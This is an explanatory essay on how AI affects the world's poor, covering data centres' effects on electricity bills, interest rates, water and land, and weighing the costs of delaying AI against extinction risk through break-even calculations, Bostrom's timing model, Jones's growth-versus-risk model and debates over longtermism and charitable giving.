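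War in the Middle East did far more than AI to raise electricity prices in Karachi and Dhaka in 2026. Before the war, ships carried about 100 billion cubic metres of liquefied natural gas a year through the Strait of Hormuz, roughly a fifth of the world's trade in the fuel. The war disrupted these shipments, which drove gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest since the crisis of 2022–23, according to the IEA. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, quotes the agency as calling the disruption the "largest energy shock in history".

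### Household bills

Data centres that share a grid with homes can push household bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power stations and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that spending. Data centres then buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility has plenty of spare capacity and needs only $100 million a year of new equipment, the cost falls to 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it has to spend an extra $400 million a year, the cost rises to 11.7 cents, and households pay more unless the data centres cover the difference.

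New electricity demand has both raised and lowered prices in the United States. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where demand grew faster had tended to have smaller price rises over the previous five years. Many of those states had spare capacity, which the IEA says a grid needs for new demand to lower prices.

Supply was much tighter in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. For the year starting in June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 a day for each megawatt. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to that year's payments. That is about $140 per resident, though businesses pay part of it.

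Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres there were covering their current costs, but estimated that rapid growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. Regulators can shift more of the cost onto the companies. In 2025 Ohio ordered large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they had asked for, even if they used less. This protects households from paying for power lines that companies request and then don't need.

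There is good evidence of higher bills on American grids with little spare capacity, and higher bills are hardest on poor Americans. We can learn little from it about people without electricity, because they have no electricity bills. The effects of building data centres on weak grids are more relevant to them.

IFPRI warns that data centres running day and night could divert power from irrigation and cold storage in such countries, but doesn't measure how often this happens. One of its examples, a data centre in Nigeria run by the phone company MTN, is due to grow from 4.5 to 20 megawatts. Running constantly at 20 megawatts, it would use about 175 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough to give 700,000 rural households the IEA's minimum. But the data centre relies partly on diesel, so it would not take all of that power from the grid, and the grid would still need lines to reach those households.

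India's data centres may use 40–45 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030. That is more than the minimum needed to supply everyone in the world who lacks electricity, but only about 2% of India's electricity. A cluster of data centres could still strain a single city's supply.

### Borrowing costs

AI companies once paid for data centres out of their profits. The IEA says that profits can no longer cover these investments and that companies will need large amounts of outside funding. If they borrow enough, they could push up interest rates for everyone, including governments that want to build power lines.

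Electricity projects are sensitive to interest rates because nearly all of the cost comes at the start. A utility that borrows $410 to connect a home and repays it over 20 years owes about $41.80 a year at 8% interest and $44.90 at 9%. The extra percentage point raises the yearly cost by 7.5%, as much as the transformer price rise in the earlier illustration. According to the World Bank, debt made up about 80% of international public finance for clean energy in developing countries in 2024, and grants made up 13%.

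In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, warned that the AI boom could force central banks to keep interest rates higher, as the internet boom did in the late 1990s. The risk is plausible, but AI's effect on the rates poor countries already pay is hard to find. The World Bank reported that developing countries paid $741 billion more in debt repayments and interest between 2022 and 2024 than they received in new loans. Most of that period came before AI companies began borrowing heavily, and central banks had raised rates to fight inflation. The largest technology companies' spending is also only about 2% of the roughly $30 trillion the world invests each year.

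A crash could hurt poor countries as well. Turbines and memory would get cheaper, but frightened lenders often cut lending to risky borrowers first. The IMF estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, could cut world growth that year by 0.4 percentage points.

The credit-rating agency Moody's is more concerned about governments' own spending on AI. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports the agency's warning that countries with tight budgets will have to choose between taking on more financial risk and joining the AI boom late. Moody's expects AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.5% a year across 106 countries, but the costs come first. Qatar can afford a $20 billion AI project equal to 9% of its national income. A poor government that tried something similar might have to postpone work on its grid or schools, though this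 would be its own choice rather than something AI companies forced on it.

### Water and land

The largest data centres use up to 22,000 cubic metres of water a day for cooling, according to IFPRI. That is about 8 million cubic metres a year, enough to irrigate roughly 800 hectares at 10,000 cubic metres per hectare. Farming takes about 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide, so data centres have little effect on the total, but they can have a large effect on supplies in a dry valley. In 2022, 72% of China's computing capacity was in places with severe water shortages.

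UNDP expects data centres to compete with communities for land as well as water and power. IFPRI describes herders in Kenya who lost grazing land to Konza Technopolis, a planned technology city for which the government acquired 5,000 hectares. But Kenya began planning Konza long before the AI boom, and the project includes much more than data centres. Although these cases show that careless siting can harm farmers and herders, they don't suggest that AI is reducing the world's food supply.

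### When AI pays for new supply

AI companies can also make energy cheaper for others by buying technologies while they are still expensive. Governments did this for solar panels, whose price has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of the total number ever made. If AI demand raised that total by 10%, panels would become about 3% cheaper. Even 10% is generous, because data centres' demand is growing only about a tenth as fast as renewable output, and much of their power will come from gas and coal. The IEA similarly found from share prices that investors don't expect AI to lift the energy industry as a whole, though they do link it to the fortunes of turbine makers, some nuclear companies and energy start-ups.

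A large early customer matters more for newer technologies. The IEA reports that one data-centre operator has ordered a battery that will store four times as much energy as the previous record. Google has supported a new kind of geothermal plant in Nevada that uses drilling methods from the oil industry to reach hot rock. If such plants become cheap, they could help Kenya and Ethiopia, which lie above some of the world's best geothermal resources. Small solar kits will benefit less, since they use ordinary panels and batteries that other industries have already made cheap.

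A data centre in a poor country can help more directly by giving a power company a reliable customer. Banks are often reluctant to lend for a power station if its only customer is a utility that pays late. IFPRI mentions a $1 billion data-centre project in Kenya, backed by Microsoft, that would run on geothermal power. A project like that could help pay for generators and lines that homes also use. But if it builds only enough generating capacity for its own servers, it takes one of the better drilling sites and the surrounding villages gain nothing.

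## What a delay would cost or spare people in need

A halt to AI development would free up memory chips and turbines, but it would also postpone anything that more capable AI might do for poor people. Some people would die waiting if that AI would have cured malaria. But if development would have ended in a catastrophe that killed everyone, the halt would also save people who had no say in the race, such as a farmer in Niger who can't vote in American elections and owns no shares in OpenAI.

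### A break-even calculation

Suppose a year's delay costs 5 million lives that AI would have saved, which is roughly the number of children who die each year before they turn five. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If the delay lowers the chance of everyone's death by *p*, it saves 8.2 billion × *p* lives on average, so it breaks even when

8.2 billion × *p* = 5 million.

That makes *p* about 0.06 percentage points, or one chance in 1,640.

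Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction would accept the delay if it removed just over 1/80 of that risk, but someone who puts the chance at 0.05% would reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe.

The toll could also be much higher than 5 million. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent all those deaths, the break-even point would rise to 0.76 percentage points.

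The calculation depends on four disputed assumptions: that AI would save these lives soon, that delay makes AI safer, that only people alive today count, and that every life counts the same.

### How soon AI would save lives

New medicines have to pass clinical trials, and poor people often wait years longer for them than rich people do. Doctors in rich countries began using effective combinations of HIV drugs in 1996. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, although AIDS was killing more than a million people there each year.

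If AI's benefits grow gradually, the loss of life from a delay is spread over more years but isn't reduced. Suppose AI would save half a million lives in its first year, a million in its second, and so on up to 5 million in its tenth year and every year after that. If it arrives a year late, it saves half a million fewer people in each of the first ten years, which still adds up to 5 million.

It matters more how many of those lives depend on the AI that a halt would delay. Cheap prevention or treatment could already save many of the children who die of pneumonia, diarrhoea or malaria. Most AI tools that help farmers are small, and a moratorium on superintelligence could exempt them. If only one in five of the 5 million lives depended on more capable general AI, the break-even point would fall to about 0.01 percentage points.

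Governments that wanted a delay could also pay to save people in other ways. Insecticide-treated bed nets save a life for about $4,000 on average, according to *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). At that price, saving 5 million people would cost $20 billion, less than 3% of what the four largest AI investors expect to spend in 2026. Malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year, so nets alone couldn't save that many, and many other health programmes cost more per life saved. Rich countries could afford even several times the price, but their recent aid cuts are a good reason to doubt that they would pay it.

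### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Supporters of a delay expect researchers to use the time to learn how to control AI. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could drive research underground or into less careful countries. If it exempted the military, it could push AI towards destructive uses. Unused advances could accumulate during the pause, and a short pause could become an unintended permanent ban.

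Suppose a year's delay has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by half a percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, the delay would lower the risk by 0.1 points, which is enough to justify it. If the chances were 55% and 45%, the average reduction would be 0.05 points, and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. A badly run delay could therefore be a mistake even if AI is very dangerous.

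### How fast extra income loses value

The break-even calculation counts only deaths, but AI might also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs higher incomes against the risk of extinction. In the simplest version, AI raises everyone's income by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones acknowledges that he made up the risk figures.

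A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as this ratio is below 10, which is the 10% gain divided by the 1% risk. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less, so at some point they should stop.

How long people should keep using AI depends on how fast extra income loses its value. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. Economists call this logarithmic utility. People should then use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, even though the total risk of extinction would reach 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total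 risk has reached 4%. Both results assume a yearly extinction risk of 1%. If it is 2%, people shouldn't use AI at all in either case.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| What each doubling of income adds | 10% growth a year | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
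|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the one before | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last two rows, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify much risk, because extra money soon does little more for people. Longer lives justify a much bigger risk, because in the model extra years don't lose value the way extra income does.

Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk because they need the money more. In the first model, if each doubling of consumption adds half as much benefit as the last, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a total risk of about 11% instead of 4%. But this assumes that poor people's incomes would grow as fast as everyone else's.

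Poor people could also get richer without anyone risking extinction for growth. If each doubling of income adds half as much wellbeing as the last, raising one person's income from $1,000 to $2,000 adds 40 times as much wellbeing as raising another's from $40,000 to $80,000. Rich countries already have the $1,000 needed for that raise, so sharing existing wealth would be a far safer way to help the poor.

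*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) leaves out the possibility of waiting while AI gets safer. Houlden's extension of the paper adds it, and after Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, the results favoured a pause in some cases.

### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die first. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Building it raises average life expectancy if

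(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. To find the best date, Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is

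*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if the answer is negative. The table works this out for several cases.

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall brings a 20% risk down to 18%. Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

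In later versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study a finished system. The best plan is then usually to reach that stage quickly and pause for months or a few years before release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop development long before anyone had such a system.

The model's estimate of the harm from a short wait is too high. At a death rate of one in 40, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times as many as actually die. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die this year, so they can wait longer than the table suggests.

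Average life expectancy is also an odd thing to maximise. If superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of people and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years, the average would rise from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom also includes versions of the calculation in which extra years are worth less to people who already have many, and these favour somewhat longer waits.

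In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today and doesn't recommend a policy. A critic in an online discussion still expected people to quote the paper as an argument for acceleration. Häggström, who wanted AI development to stop, reads the paper as mostly favouring speed, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

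### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by counting future people too. He argued that for someone who values all possible lives equally, safety nearly always matters more than speed. The stars in our part of the universe could support so many people that every second's delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Extinction would lose far more, because galaxies last for billions of years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years. Bostrom added that people who care only about those now alive would have to balance safety against speed.

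Greaves and MacAskill defend a broader view called strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. Their most cautious estimate is that 10¹⁴ people have yet to live. If all of them count, a delay that causes 5 million deaths would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 20 million.

They apply the same reasoning to charity. Spending $100 on bed nets saves 0.025 lives on average. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On the cautious estimate of future people, $100 spent on AI safety would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. They acknowledge that no hard evidence supports the AI figures, and that the argument fails if future wellbeing is discounted even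 modestly each year.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that preventing one cause of extinction leaves all the others, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If other causes had a 20% chance of wiping out humanity each century, people would last about five more centuries on average. At 10 billion lives a century, that means 50 billion future people instead of 100 trillion. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save 0.05 lives, only twice as many as spending it on bed nets, and the figures are far too uncertain for a factor of two to mean much. Longtermists can answer that humanity may become much safer after this century, but their argument then depends on that happening.

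Other critics think longtermism gives people an excuse to neglect present suffering. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that longtermism makes disasters seem less urgent if humanity would survive them, even when they kill huge numbers of people. Crary also argues that it leaves unjust economic systems unexamined, and thinks this is why it appeals to billionaires. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* points out that money spent preparing for future pandemics can't also be spent treating today's preventable diseases.

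*Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* argues that longtermists still consider smaller catastrophes terrible, and consider extinction worse. That describes their values fairly, but it won't help a patient whose clinic loses its funding to a cause they rank higher.

The benefits to people alive today are enough to justify preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Jones values an American life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth about $100,000 per person. Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices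 on people today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which voters could accept.

### Putting the worst-off first

Many philosophers believe that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, a view called prioritarianism. Suppose the poorest tenth of the world's people count three times as much as everyone else, and all 5 million people who would die during the delay are among them. The harm from the delay then triples, but preventing extinction also becomes more valuable, because extinction would kill the poorest tenth too. The break-even point rises from 0.06 percentage points to 0.15, a small change compared with the disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

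Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. If they were given priority, the best launch date would therefore be earlier. This argument is convincing for a dying patient who would get treatment that superintelligence made possible. For the poor, its strength depends on who shares in the benefits, which Bostrom leaves for others to consider.

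Bostrom also claims that poor people tend to have fewer years left, even though poor countries have younger populations. That isn't true everywhere. The median age is about 16 in Niger and about 49 in Japan. A 16-year-old in Niger can expect to live roughly another 50 years, while a 49-year-old in Japan can expect fewer than 40. By Bostrom's reasoning, a young person in Niger may have more reason to wait for safer AI than a middle-aged person in Japan.

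Longtermism can also favour people in rich countries over the poor. Crary criticises a longtermist who argued that saving lives in rich countries matters more for humanity's future because people there are more innovative. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* objects that critics have quoted the argument selectively, and explains that it concerned the effects of saving a life on later generations. Still, anyone who judges lives by their effects on the distant future may end up valuing poor people's lives less, which is what prioritarians most want to avoid.

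### Where the next dollar goes

Donors who worry about both poverty and AI have to decide how to split their money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $300 million for 2023–2025 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. In early 2025 it also offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Five years earlier, it was spending less than $30 million a year on all its AI risk work, according to Greaves and MacAskill. The Gates Foundation, which works mainly on global health and poverty, planned to spend $9 billion in 2026.

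A donor choosing between global health and AI safety needs to know what the next dollar would do in each field. The first dollars in any field usually go to the best projects, and later ones to projects that achieve less. Global health gets far more money from donors than AI safety does, but that difference alone isn't enough to decide where to give.

Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions can be used to compare AI safety with bed nets, counting only people alive today. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove a hundredth of that risk, the money saves 82,000 people on average, or one for every $12,000. Bed nets save a life for every $4,000. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, AI safety saves a life for every $1,200. The two save lives at the same cost when the chance is about 0.3%. Many AI researchers think the danger is greater than that, so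 a donor who agrees with them might prefer AI safety without giving any weight to future generations. The comparison is weakest in its guess about what $1 billion would achieve, which nobody has been able to test.

Which donation saves more lives also depends on how much other people give. Suppose that when AI safety receives $100 million a year, another $1 million saves 500 lives on average, and that this number halves each time the field's funding doubles. At $200 million a year, another $1 million saves 250 lives, the same as $1 million spent on bed nets. Above that level, donors should choose the nets, even though AI safety was the better investment until then.

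Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends on how neglected the far future is. They aren't sure it would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best ways to protect the future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly find that the usual arguments support only a minimal longtermism, which leaves open how much more society should invest.

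The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Crary quotes, prefers to help people escape poverty and get an education. He thinks doing so is as likely to help as almost anything else if this is a critical moment in history, and that the money will still have done some good if it isn't. Recent aid cuts may have strengthened the case for such giving by leaving some of the cheapest life-saving programmes short of money.
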